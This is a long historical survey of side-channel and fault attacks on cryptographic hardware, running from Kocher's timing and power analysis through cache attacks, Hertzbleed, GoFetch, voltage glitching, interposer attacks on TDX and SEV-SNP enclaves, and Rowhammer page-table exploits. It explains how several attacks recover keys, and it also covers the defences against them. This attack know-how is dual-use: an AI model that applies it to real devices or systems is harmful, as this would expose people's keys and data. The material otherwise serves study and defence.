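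With the toy RSA key n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the ciphertext 31 decrypts to 4. Before decrypting, the computer picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies the ciphertext by 2³ = 8. This gives 248, which is 17 modulo 33. The computer then raises 17 to the secret power 7 and gets 8. Decryption has turned the factor 2³ back into 2, so the computer divides by 2 to get the correct answer, 4. The attacker knows that he sent 31 but not that the computer worked on 17, so he can't predict how long any step should take. The computer needs a fresh random number each time, though Kocher showed that it can derive one from the last with little computation, by squaring.

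Blinding doesn't hide the average time, which still reveals roughly how many 1s the exponent contains. Kocher also admitted that blinding is not provably secure, since someone could deliberately build a device whose timing reveals each bit regardless of the input. He expected neither problem to matter much in practice.

### Sorting power measurements

The day after Kocher's announcement, another reader suggested measuring the current flowing into a chip's power pins. American engineers had noticed power-line modulation in cipher machines in the 1950s, but the public did not learn how much a chip's power supply could reveal until 1998. *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, gave the details.

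The attacker puts a small resistor in the device's power line and records the voltage across it many thousands of times during each encryption. Suitable equipment cost less than $400. Sometimes a single recording, called a trace, is enough to reveal the key. All 16 rounds of DES were visible in a trace from a typical smart card. In a simple implementation of RSA, squarings and multiplications may look different, so the attacker can read the secret exponent from the trace. Programmers can mostly prevent this by making the device run the same instructions whatever the key.

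Differential power analysis works even then, because the current also depends slightly on the data. Against DES, the attacker records traces of many encryptions along with the ciphertexts. In the last round, each of the eight S-box tables takes six bits that he can compute from the ciphertext, combined with six unknown key bits. He guesses those key bits, then works backwards through the table for each ciphertext to predict one particular bit that the chip held just before the last round.

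He sorts the traces into two piles by whether the predicted bit is 0 or 1, averages each pile, and subtracts one average from the other. If the guess is wrong, the prediction is right only about half the time, so the piles are practically random and the difference shrinks towards zero as he adds traces. If the guess is right, the piles separate the encryptions in which the chip handled a 0 from those in which it handled a 1. The difference is still flat at most moments, but it spikes when the chip was using that bit.

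Each of the eight tables requires only 64 guesses, so the attacker needs at most 512 tests to find 48 of the 56 key bits, and can then try all 256 possibilities for the remaining eight. He doesn't need to know much about how the chip works, or when it uses the bit, because the position of the spike shows when that happens.

The effect can be much smaller than the noise in a single trace. In one measurement it was about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point. On a smart card running AES, Kocher and colleagues later found an average reading of 116.9 units when the chosen bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 in both cases. An attacker therefore learns little about the bit from one reading. But with 4,000 traces, the random error in the difference between the averages is only about 0.3 units, so the five-unit difference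 is easy to detect.

By 1999 Kocher's group had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Some vulnerable products had passed security reviews because the reviewers processed their measurements too naively. Shielding and added noise, like random delays, only force the attacker to collect more traces. A better option is to replace the key after every transaction, for instance with a hash of the old one, so that the attacker can't combine traces from different transactions. But both parties then have to keep their keys synchronized, which doesn't suit every system.

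### Masking, and why its proofs failed

Masking protects a device whose key can't change so often. For each sensitive value x, the device picks a random number m and handles only the two shares m and x ⊕ m. Each share on its own is random, for the same reason that a one-time-pad ciphertext is, so no spike appears if the attacker sorts traces by a predicted bit of x. To look up x in a table S, the device first builds a scrambled copy in which position x ⊕ m contains S[x] ⊕ m′, where m′ is another random number.

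An attacker can still combine two points of the same trace, one for each share. Splitting x into more shares makes this much harder because, with enough noise, the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of shares. Designers could prove that no single value in such a calculation depended on the secret.

The proofs were correct, but they assumed that a chip leaks information only about the values in the algorithm, one at a time. A real chip's power consumption also depends on how many bits flip when a new value replaces an old one. If a register, a small storage cell in the processor, holds the mask m and then receives the masked secret x ⊕ m, the bits that flip are m ⊕ (x ⊕ m) = x. The mask cancels, and the power consumption depends directly on the secret x.

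Circuits can also leak secrets before their signals settle. To multiply two secret bits x = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and y = b₀ ⊕ b₁, a masked circuit may XOR a fresh random bit r with the four products a₀b₀, a₀b₁, a₁b₀ and a₁b₁. The XOR of the four products is xy, and r is supposed to hide it. But signals take slightly different times to travel through a chip. If r arrives last, the output wire carries the unmasked xy for a fraction of a nanosecond. The proofs covered only the final value on each wire, not these brief wrong values, called glitches.

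In 2005 Stefan Mangard and colleagues had a chip made with two masked versions of AES and showed that both leaked because of glitches. The following year Svetla Nikova and colleagues proposed threshold implementations, in which every part of the circuit lacks at least one share of the secret. A glitch in one part can't expose the secret because that part never receives enough information to reconstruct it. This protection holds only if the shares are uniformly random and neighbouring parts don't influence each other electrically.

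### Timing a web server

Many readers of Kocher's announcement thought timing attacks could not work over a network. Kuhn estimated that even careful averaging would hardly measure anything finer than a millisecond on a local network, while Kocher's attack needed microsecond precision. For several years, researchers mostly aimed timing attacks at smart cards.

Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), extracted private RSA keys over a local network from a web server that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. The server worked modulo the secret primes p and q, so they didn't know the intermediate values and couldn't follow the calculation step by step as Kocher had done. They instead sent numbers close to a prime and used the response time to judge whether each was above or below it, much as the acoustic attack on GnuPG did ten years later. Kocher had sketched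 this method in 1996. In RSAREF, reducing a number modulo p took 42.1 microseconds on average if the number was smaller than p, and 73.9 if it was larger.

The attack took about a million queries. Blinding, the remedy, had been public for more than seven years. OpenSSL already included it, but its developers had left it off by default. They soon switched it on.

### AES and the cache

Kocher had also warned in one sentence that cache hits could affect the timing of ciphers "if tables in memory are not used identically in every encryption". AES, which the US standards institute NIST selected in 2000, usually runs fastest when a program looks up its values in tables. According to Aly and ElGayyar's *Attacking AES Using Bernstein's Attack on Modern Processors*, NIST nevertheless held that AES was not vulnerable to timing attacks. Finney recalled in *AES cache timing attack* (2005) that reviewers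 had marked down other ciphers for uneven running times during the selection, but that nobody had expected cache misses to matter so much.

In April 2005 Daniel Bernstein extracted a complete AES key from a server on another computer. In the first round of AES, each table lookup depends on X ⊕ K, where X is a byte of the message and K is a byte of the key. On a similar machine with a known key, Bernstein measured which values of X ⊕ K made encryption slightly slower. He then found which values of X were slow on the target. Comparing the two patterns revealed 105 of the 128 key bits (Bernstein 2005, *AES cache timing attack*), and he found the other 23 by trying all 8.4 million possibilities. Finney fairly called the server "somewhat artificial", because it reported how long each encryption had taken. An attacker would need many more requests against an ordinary server.

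In *Cache attacks and countermeasures*, Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005) made the attack much more precise by running it from a program on the same machine, with no special privileges. The program fills part of the cache with its own data, triggers the encryption of a known message, and then times how long its data takes to read back. Slow reads show where the cipher's lookups have pushed the data out. When a cache line holds 16 table entries, the first round of encryption reveals only half of each key byte, but lookups in the second round can supply the rest. The researchers recovered the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition after 800 writes, which took 65 milliseconds. In a separate attack, they only monitored the cache and did not need to know the messages or the ciphertexts.

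Timing attacks on AES improved quickly. *Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES* (Mironov, 2006) describes an attack based on timing alone that needed 8,192 measurements under ideal conditions, almost 10,000 times fewer than the best earlier attack of its type. The public catalogue of security flaws normally lists bugs in particular products, but one entry, *CVE-2005-1797 (GCVE-0-2005-1797)* (CIRCL, 2005), attributes the flaw to "the design of Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)". Intel and other manufacturers later added processor instructions that compute AES without tables in memory, which removed this leak for programs that use them.

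### Constant-time code

The standard defense against timing attacks is constant-time code, in which branches, memory addresses and instruction timings do not depend on secrets. The total time may still vary, for example with message length, as long as the variation does not depend on the secret.

A program can choose between a and b according to a secret bit without branching. It creates a mask M that is all 1s if the bit is 1 and all 0s otherwise, then computes (a AND M) OR (b AND NOT M), which takes the same work either way. To look up a secret position in a table, the program can read every entry and use masks to keep only the one it needs, which is safe but slow. Writing such code is still very hard, according to *DALC-CT* (2026), because a programmer has to understand the compiler, the timing of each instruction and the processor's internal workings.

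Compiler settings can expose carefully written code to timing attacks, as happened with Kyber, a key-agreement system designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST standardised it in 2024 as ML-KEM. Its official reference code had no branches or memory addresses that depended on secrets, but it divided a secret number by 3,329, and division instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. Compilers usually replace division by a constant with multiplication, so a programmer who inspected the compiled program would typically find no division instruction. But Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found in *KyberSlash* that setting a common compiler to produce a smaller program, as developers often do for small devices, could make it keep the division.

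The researchers sent the target specially made ciphertexts whose decryption depended on a small part of the key, and learned the result from how long the division took. One version of the attack recovered a Kyber key from a small Arm processor within four minutes in all ten attempts. Another took two to four hours on a Raspberry Pi and also succeeded in all ten attempts. The researchers then searched more than 1,000 implementations of various ciphers for similar problems and found several more. In 1996, Kocher had already listed both division instructions and compiler optimisations as sources of timing variation.

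One solution is to enforce the rules after the compiler has done its other work, as the compiler described in *FreeSBee* (2026) does. Its developers checked it on AES by measuring running times and analysing the compiled program.

### A leak inside certified chips

Evaluators missed a similar flaw in Infineon security chips for 14 years. The chips sign with ECDSA, a widely used scheme that needs a new secret number k for each signature. A signature contains two public numbers, r and s, with s = k⁻¹(h + rd) modulo a public number N, where h is the message's hash and d is the private key. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can compute d = (sk − h)/r, modulo N.

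The chips computed k⁻¹ with the Euclidean algorithm, a long series of divisions with remainder. Both the number of divisions and the time each takes depend on the input. Roche first worked out the attack on a smart card that had a similar chip and could run outside software. He then held an electromagnetic probe close to the chip inside a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, and measured the individual divisions. Infineon had multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but that number was short enough for him to try every possibility. Roche had to reconstruct the algorithm from his measurements, without the source code that evaluators at this level normally see.

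An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device. Calculating a working copy of the victim's login key then took Roche about a day, and he thought better engineering could cut this to less than an hour. All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 are vulnerable, as are newer Infineon chips that use the same library. SC Media reports that Infineon had tested a corrected library by July 2024, three months after Roche reported the flaw. Roche still advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, which was sensible because stolen passwords are a far more common danger than an attack by an expert with a laboratory.

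### When the processor breaks the rules

Constant-time code relies on the processor taking the same time to execute an instruction whatever the data. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Hertzbleed* (2022) that modern processors can break this assumption for all instructions at once. When a processor reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock frequency, which makes everything take longer. Power consumption depends on the data, so the frequency does too. This turns a power leak into a timing leak, which an attacker can measure remotely without an oscilloscope.

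In one test, the researchers repeated the same instruction on binary numbers containing 16, 32 or 48 ones. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz, and spent more time at the lower frequency when there were more ones. To get a key, they attacked SIKE, which was then a candidate for a post-quantum standard. They sent ciphertexts that made the calculation get stuck on zeros for certain values of a key bit. Processing zeros uses less power, so the processor ran faster and replied sooner. Over a network, they recovered the full key from Cloudflare's constant-time implementation in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89 hours.

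According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its processors' internal code. Turning off the highest frequencies usually stops the leak but makes the processor much slower. Cloudflare and Microsoft instead rejected the dangerous ciphertexts, which slowed SIKE decryption by 5% and 11% respectively. While the researchers kept Hertzbleed secret at Intel's request, another group independently found how to exploit the same zeros by power analysis. A purely mathematical attack soon broke SIKE, but in 2023 the Hertzbleed researchers extended their method to ECDSA and Classic McEliece, another post-quantum system.

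Hertzbleed also makes it harder to decide what a security proof can leave out. *SCHERI* (2026) proves that a processor design protects constant-time programs against attackers who observe its timing and internal state. The proof explicitly excludes power analysis, as is normal, but on a processor that adjusts its frequency, differences in power can cause differences in timing.

GoFetch (2024) undermined another rule of constant-time code, that a program must not use a secret as a memory address. A prefetcher is a part of the processor that loads data into the cache before a program requests it. Most prefetchers predict the next address from the addresses a program has already used. The one in Apple's M-series chips also uses the contents of memory. If a value resembles an address, the prefetcher loads the data stored at that address, even if the value is part of a secret calculation.

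In *GoFetch*, Chen, Wang and colleagues chose inputs that would produce a value resembling a memory address only if a guess about the key was right, then checked the cache to see whether the prefetcher had reacted. Against OpenSSL's key-agreement code, they guessed six bits at a time, so only one of 64 guesses triggered the prefetcher. Recovering the whole key took 2.3 hours. For Kyber, 59 minutes of measurements revealed 392 of the key's 512 numbers, and working out the rest took another five hours of calculation.

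Researchers had discovered this prefetcher in 2022 but thought it reacted only when a program went through a list of addresses, which encryption code rarely does. Chen's group found that almost any program could trigger it. OpenSSL's developers replied that attacks from another program on the same machine were outside their threat model. Software can switch the prefetcher off on the M3 chip with an existing setting. According to the *GoFetch* website, an outside developer found a hidden switch for the M1 and M2 in April 2024, but macOS did not support it at the time.

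### Timing an AI accelerator

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) extends these attacks to secrets that a computer never stores as a string of bits. Intel's newer server processors contain a unit that multiplies matrices to speed up AI models. To save power, the processor switches off parts of this unit when it is idle. The paper reports that waking the unit can delay an instruction by up to 20,000 clock cycles. An attacker's program on the same processor core can time its own matrix multiplication to infer whether another program has used the unit recently.

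Some AI models stop computing early when they are confident of an answer, and models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training. The response time can therefore indicate whether an example was in the training data. For one such model, the attackers judged this correctly 81% of the time without seeing any of the model's output. In models that send each input to one of several specialised parts, they could also identify the chosen part, with 100% accuracy in their test. The attack doesn't apply to a model that does the same amount of work for every input.

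Kalyanapu and colleagues also used the delay as a covert channel and found it 70,000 times faster than an earlier remote attack on their network. Such comparisons deserve caution. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer reviewed 83 papers on side channels inside processors in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) and found an average of 5.72 flaws per paper in how researchers measured or reported performance. They warn that speeds from different set-ups are often not comparable.

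Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the worst variants. The discoverers think the most practical general fix is to power down the unit whenever the processor switches between programs, which raises power consumption by 2% to 12%.

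## Induced faults, from RSA smart cards to processor enclaves, 1996 to 2026

Timing and power attacks work on a computer that makes no errors. In September 1996, three researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, announced that a computer's errors can reveal much more, and that one incorrect RSA signature may reveal the whole private key. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001) describes the method in full.

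### One wrong signature

The attack exploits the usual RSA shortcut of calculating modulo each secret prime separately and then combining the results. A toy key might have N = 143 = 11 × 13, public exponent e = 7 and secret exponent d = 103. The signature on the message 5 is then 5¹⁰³ mod 143. The computer gets 4 modulo 11 and 8 modulo 13, and combines them into 125, the only number below 143 with those remainders. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent, because 125⁷ mod 143 = 5, which is the message.

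Suppose a voltage glitch disturbs the second half, and the computer gets 9 modulo 13 instead of 8. The combined signature is then 48. An attacker who raises 48 to the seventh power gets 126 modulo 143, not 5. Because the first half was correct, 126 and 5 still agree modulo 11, so their difference, 121, is a multiple of 11. The greatest common divisor of 121 and 143 is 11, one of the secret primes. Euclid's algorithm finds such a divisor in a fraction of a second, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

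In general, if F is a faulty signature on a message x, the attacker computes gcd(x − Fᵉ, N). The Bellcore team first compared a faulty signature with a correct one on the same message, which here gives gcd(125 − 48, 143) = 11. Arjen Lenstra then noticed that the attacker could use the message itself in place of the correct signature.

The kind and number of errors don't matter, as long as they affect only one of the halves. RSA without the shortcut is much harder to attack this way. Boneh and colleagues estimated that an attack would require about 1,000 faulty signatures, each with a single flipped bit.

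### Checking before release

The simplest defence is for the device to verify each signature before releasing it. In the example, the computer would raise 48 to the seventh power, find that the result wasn't 5, and withhold the signature. The time this check takes depends on the public exponent. With the common choice of 65,537, it takes 17 multiplications, a small fraction of the work of signing. With an exponent that has as many digits as N, it would take about four times as long as signing.

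Adi Shamir proposed a faster check for long exponents. The device picks a small random number r and does both calculations modulo pr and qr instead of p and q. If both are correct, the results must agree modulo r. With a 32-bit r, only about one random error in four billion would go undetected, though the check misses errors in the step that combines the two results. Adding random data to the message before signing also stops the one-signature attack, since the attacker no longer knows the full number the device signed.

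Checking the result doesn't help if the fault changes stored data before the calculation starts. In the Fiat–Shamir protocol, which lets a device prove its identity, the device picks a random number and waits for a challenge. If a bit of that number flips during the wait, the device correctly calculates its reply from the wrong number, and around ten such replies expose its secret. Boneh and colleagues therefore recommended error-detecting bits for internal memory as well.

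They described their attacks as theoretical, and expected that the tamper sensors in most smart cards would make it not worthwhile to induce useful faults. But they pointed out that errors also occur without an attacker. Some Pentium processors of 1994 divided certain numbers wrongly, and a single error of this kind while an authority was signing a website certificate could reveal the authority's private key to anyone who received the certificate.

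### Faults in DES

Bellcore said in its publicity that the attack did not apply to secret-key ciphers such as DES, which lack the algebraic structure it exploits. A few weeks later, Biham and Shamir (1996) answered with an attack on DES that they called differential fault analysis, described in *Research Announcement*, a draft dated 18 October.

In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker has a device encrypt the same message twice and flips a bit just before the last round of the second run. The ciphertext contains the half-block that entered that round, so the attacker knows the input to each S-box in both runs, except for the key bits mixed into it. From the other half of the ciphertext, he can work out how the S-box outputs differed. He then tries all 64 values of the six key bits at an affected S-box and keeps those that would produce this difference. Under IBM's design rule, at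 most eight pairs of inputs with the same difference can share an output difference, so no more than 16 candidates survive the first fault, and further faults soon leave only one.

Ordinary differential cryptanalysis of DES is impractical because a pattern of differences has to survive most of the cipher. Biham and Shamir needed only 200 ciphertexts because a fault in the last round creates a difference that passes through very little of it. Anderson and Kuhn, in *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, reduced this to fewer than ten, using a kind of fault that people had already caused in real smart cards. A brief disturbance of the power or clock can make a processor miss an instruction, such as the jump back for another round. The card then outputs a ciphertext after too few rounds, which is easy to break.

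### A camera flash

By 2002 many chips had circuits that detected glitches and reset the processor. That year Skorobogatov and Anderson showed in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* that light could also cause faults. They removed the packaging from a common microcontroller and put the bare chip under a microscope at 1,500 times magnification. They then taped a $30 second-hand camera flash to the microscope's video port and narrowed the beam with a hole in a piece of aluminium foil.

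Light makes a transistor conduct. Skorobogatov and Anderson used a flash and a microscope to set any bit they chose in a chip's 68 bytes of working memory. Light on one spot in a memory cell changed the cell to 1, and light on another spot changed it to 0. The flash was cheap and they already had the microscope. No earlier attack on individual transistors had needed so little equipment. Engineers had used lasers to imitate radiation damage in chips since the 1960s, but Skorobogatov and Anderson could find no published work on using light to control a chip.

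They understood that the technique had worked for the Bellcore attack against at least one smart card then on sale, but gave no details because they were worried about American copyright law. A metal layer over the chip offered limited protection, since an attacker could shine an infrared laser through the back. They proposed circuits that carry each bit on a pair of wires, with low-high for 0 and high-low for 1. If both wires go high, this triggers an alarm and the chip can lock itself. In November 2026 AMD was still building protection for the back of the chip into its Versal line, according to Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

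### Errors that nobody induced

In 2023 Keegan Ryan, Kaiwen He, George Arnold Sullivan and Nadia Heninger recovered RSA keys from errors that no one had induced. They studied SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, in which the server signs data from each new connection. That data includes a secret known only to the two ends of the connection, so an eavesdropper can't use Lenstra's formula directly. Researchers had believed that this kept SSH safe from anyone who only listened.

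However, the usual signature format surrounds a short hash with fixed padding. The eavesdropper may therefore be missing only 256 bits of a 2,048-bit number, and can recover them with a method related to the one Don Coppersmith devised for partly known primes. The four researchers searched about 5.2 billion SSH records and found more than 590,000 invalid signatures. Nearly 5,000 of these revealed a private key, exposing 189 different keys in total.

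That is only about one record in a million, but the listener just has to wait. The keys came from devices by a few manufacturers whose own SSH software did not check signatures before sending them, although this remedy had been public for 27 years. OpenSSH, the most widely used version, does check them.

### Faults from software

Until 2017, someone who wanted to cause a fault in a processor's calculations generally had to have the device at hand. Adrian Tang, Simha Sethumadhavan and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University then did it with a program alone, in an attack they called CLKSCREW. (Programs could already flip bits in memory chips by reading the same rows over and over, an effect called Rowhammer.)

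Phone processors save energy by changing their clock frequency and voltage, both of which the operating system chooses. Signals must travel through a circuit and settle between one clock tick and the next. A higher frequency gives them less time, and a lower voltage slows the transistors. If the frequency is too high for the voltage, the circuit stores a value before the correct one arrives. The hardware of the Nexus 6 phone did not stop the operating system from choosing an unsafe combination.

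The Columbia team briefly pushed a processor core past its limits while it ran code in TrustZone, a protected area that Arm designed to be out of the operating system's reach. They extracted an AES key by differential fault analysis. In a second attack, they corrupted a signature check so that the phone loaded protected software they had signed themselves.

Two years later Kit Murdock and colleagues did much the same to Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, or enclave, meant to protect a program even from the owner of the machine. Their attack, Plundervolt, lowered the processor's voltage through a control that Intel had not officially documented but that enthusiasts had worked out and used to keep laptops cool. The attack requires administrator rights, but SGX was supposed to withstand an administrator. SGX encrypts the enclave's memory and detects changes to it, but if a multiplication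 goes wrong inside the processor, the processor encrypts the wrong result as if it were correct.

Murdock's team used the Bellcore method to get an RSA key from a single faulty result inside an enclave. They also recovered an AES key from code that used Intel's AES instructions, which had removed the cache leak. Two other groups reported similar voltage attacks, VoltJockey and V0LTpwn, at about the same time. Intel released updates that switched off the voltage control and let a remote customer verify that it was off.

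In 2021 Zitai Chen and colleagues bypassed this fix with hardware. They attached a board costing about $30 to the wires that carry commands to the voltage regulator, and caused the same faults. Intel replied that opening the case was outside the SGX threat model.

### Memory that the processor can't trust

Newer enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Intel designed TDX and AMD designed SEV-SNP to keep out the hypervisor, the provider's software that runs the virtual machines. Before sending any secrets, a customer can ask for an attestation report, the hardware's signed statement of what software it started.

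The first version of SGX kept a tree of counters to check that data read from memory was current, but it protected only about 128 megabytes. The server designs must protect hundreds of gigabytes, so Intel and AMD left the counters out. They also used deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext.

In 2025 researchers exploited these shortcuts with interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its socket. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded memory traffic. When a program handles a value that has few possibilities, such as a small piece of the secret number k in an ECDSA signature, the attacker can build a dictionary of ciphertexts, look up each piece and recover the signing key. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on timing.

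WireTap worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. In October the same researchers extended the attack to DDR5, the current generation, in *TEE.fail*. Earlier work had put the price of equipment for tapping a memory bus at around $170,000, but CyberInsider reports that they built theirs for under $1,000, partly from second-hand laboratory equipment. They extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP on fully updated machines, including in some cases the keys that sign attestation reports. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could also use the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, and run AI workloads without any enclave while appearing to have one.

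Battering RAM, an active attack also from 2025, used an interposer that cost about $50 and secretly changed memory addresses so that two addresses led to the same location. An attacker could then copy the ciphertext from a protected location and put it back later. DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which makes this attack impractical.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to interfere with DDR5, using a board with $159 worth of parts. The board corrupts a write command so that the memory module rejects it, then blocks the wire that would report the error. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot tell that the write failed.

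On TDX, DDRop lets an attacker's virtual machine reach any location in memory. When Intel's trusted firmware creates a page table, which lists where a virtual machine's memory is located, it first fills the table with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker left there beforehand. The researchers used this access to overwrite the record of what software their virtual machine had started, and the hardware then signed a report describing the virtual machine as trusted. In TDX's default mode, they could also corrupt another customer's settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, which let them copy that customer's memory unencrypted. A stronger optional mode blocks this second attack but not the forged report.

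### Software attacks on AMD's enclaves

Several attacks of 2026 didn't need an interposer. StackWarp, which researchers at the German institute CISPA disclosed in January, affects all AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 if two threads share a core. A program's stack is an area of memory that holds, among other things, the place to return to after a subtask. AMD's processors have a "stack engine" that tracks the top of the stack, and an undocumented bit switches the engine on and off. According to *StackWarp*, the two threads share this bit, but the processor doesn't synchronise its effects correctly. A malicious hypervisor on one thread can therefore shift the stack of a protected virtual machine on the other by a chosen amount.

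The program then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) lists successful attacks on OpenSSH, on sudo (which grants administrator rights on Linux) and on RSA keys. The RSA attack needed one faulty signature, as the Bellcore attack had. AMD released a microcode fix.

Mior, an attack from ETH Zurich, corrupts AMD's memory protection while the server is starting. A security processor on AMD's chips fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. *Mior* (2026) describes how to reroute these writes to a device the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card because they believed that the security processor reads the values back, and the card could return them. Start-up finished normally, but part of the real table had no valid entries, and the hypervisor could rewrite that part.

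They then turned on debugging in a virtual machine that forbade it, and read and changed its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They also forged attestation reports. The attacker has to control both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server. The team tested only one processor, a Zen 5 model. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an earlier way of corrupting the same table on every AMD processor with SEV-SNP.

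Skyfall, which became public in the same week of November 2026, reads data without causing an error in the victim's calculations. A hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has copied some of the machine's saved state into its cache, and it doesn't clean up properly after the failure. *SKYFALL* (2027) traces the leak to a short hash that the processor uses to predict where data is in the cache. Because different addresses can share a hash, an attacker can choose one that matches the secret's and briefly access the secret. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, though they had altered the victim's system to pause at the right moment. They think a real attacker could reach that moment by running the virtual machine one step at a time.

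AMD issued firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated August 2026, and planned to send server makers further updates in November and December.

### Whether physical attacks count

AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no fix for Battering RAM, because the attack is outside the company's published threat model. Intel (2025) took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD did issue a correction for Mior, because its threat model covers attackers who alter the BIOS but not those who plug in a $50 circuit board.

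The researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing to protect data from the cloud provider itself, which has physical possession of the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that installing their board takes one short visit. A technician could install it, somebody could tamper with the memory modules during delivery, or the authorities could demand access. After that, the attacker works entirely in software.

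Intel and AMD published this exclusion, so customers who read the technical documents were warned. Enclaves also remain useful against an intruder who takes over a hypervisor remotely, which is probably a more common danger than a rogue technician tampering with the hardware. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with a product whose main purpose is to remove the need to trust the provider.

Stolen attestation keys further weaken the vendors' position, because guards and locked racks protect only the servers in the data center. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and forge reports with it, impersonating a protected machine to customers anywhere. Customers can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from machines that a known provider has registered as its own, but this requires them to trust the provider again.

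A thorough repair would restore the counters and use encryption that gives a different result each time the same data is written. The designers left both out because they take up memory and slow the processor's access to it. An update can't easily add them to chips already in use.

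## Rowhammer, 2012 to 2026

An attacker can carry out Rowhammer with only a program that reads memory, whereas disturbing a processor's voltage requires access to its power controls or wiring. Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which memory addresses each one may use, and this works only if reading one address doesn't change the data at any other. On many memory chips made since about 2010, a program that reads the same few addresses often enough can change data belonging to other programs or to the operating system.

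### How reading one row changes another

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips, which store each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh its rows of cells regularly by reading each row and writing the same values back. The memory controller, part of the processor, sends the refresh commands. DDR3 and DDR4 memory normally refreshes each row every 64 milliseconds.

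To read one bit, the chip has to activate the whole row that contains it. It raises the voltage on a wire along the row, which connects all the row's capacitors to amplifiers, and then restores the charge that the reading used up. Each time the voltage rises and falls, the cells in neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. If this happens many thousands of times before the neighbours' next refresh, the weakest cells lose so much that the chip misreads them, and the refresh writes the wrong value back at full charge.

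The program has to make sure its reads reach the chip, because the processor normally serves repeated reads from its cache. Intel and AMD processors have an instruction that removes data from the cache, and any program may use it. The program also has to alternate between two rows in the same bank, a section of the chip that can keep only one row open at a time. Each read then activates its row again. Hammering works best when the two rows are on either side of the victim row.

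Denser chips made the problem worse, because smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer to their neighbours' wires. Researchers still don't fully understand the physics. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) found that existing models did not match measurements of real chips on basics such as how many bits flip, in which direction, and after how many activations.

### What manufacturers knew

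Memory manufacturers had long known that cells can disturb each other. Intel's 1103 of 1970, the first commercially successful DRAM chip, already had the problem, and manufacturers dealt with it by isolating cells better and testing chips before sale. According to *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026), an article on Intel's website, the company observed Rowhammer failures in 2012. That year its engineers applied for patents on a command that would make a chip refresh the rows next to a heavily used one. The applications became public about 18 months later.

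Yoongu Kim and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, published the first thorough study in June 2014. They tested 129 DDR3 modules from three major manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The most vulnerable module needed only 139,000 activations to flip a bit. At roughly 50 nanoseconds each, an attacker could complete these in about seven milliseconds, well before the next refresh. The researchers also flipped bits with a short program on ordinary Intel and AMD computers, and warned that attackers might exploit the effect.

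### From a flipped bit to control of a machine

In March 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used a flipped bit to take over a computer. A random flip usually just damages a file or crashes a program. They targeted a page table, which the processor uses to translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. Each entry contains the number of a page, a 4,096-byte block of memory. Programs can't write to their own page tables, because they could then give themselves access to all of physical memory.

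The attack has three steps:

1. The program hammers its own memory until it finds a bit that flips repeatedly, in a position where a page table entry would hold part of the page number.
2. It gives that page back to the operating system, then asks for access to the same file over and over. The operating system has to create new page tables each time, so they fill much of the memory, and one of them probably lands on the page with the weak bit.
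3. It hammers again. The flip changes the page number in one entry, for instance from 1,000 to 1,016. Because so much of the memory now consists of page tables, the new number probably belongs to one of them.

The program can then write to one of its own page tables, which gives it access to any page in memory. Seaborn and Dullien used this to alter a program that runs with administrator rights. The attack did not depend on a bug in the operating system's code. Other researchers soon carried out Rowhammer attacks from web pages, on phones and between virtual machines in the cloud.

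### Faster refresh and error correction

The quickest remedy was to refresh memory more often. In 2015 Apple and other manufacturers issued firmware updates that raised the refresh rate, typically doubling it. An attacker still had 32 milliseconds between refreshes, more than four times as long as an attack on Kim's most vulnerable module required. Protecting that module would have taken about nine times the normal rate, and a bank can't serve reads while it is refreshing.

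Servers generally use error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits with each block of data. The usual code corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but it may miss three or silently "correct" them to another wrong value. Its designers were thinking of random faults, such as those from cosmic rays, which almost never flip three bits in the same small block. An attacker can aim for three flips, but causing only two will normally crash the machine and reveal the attempt.

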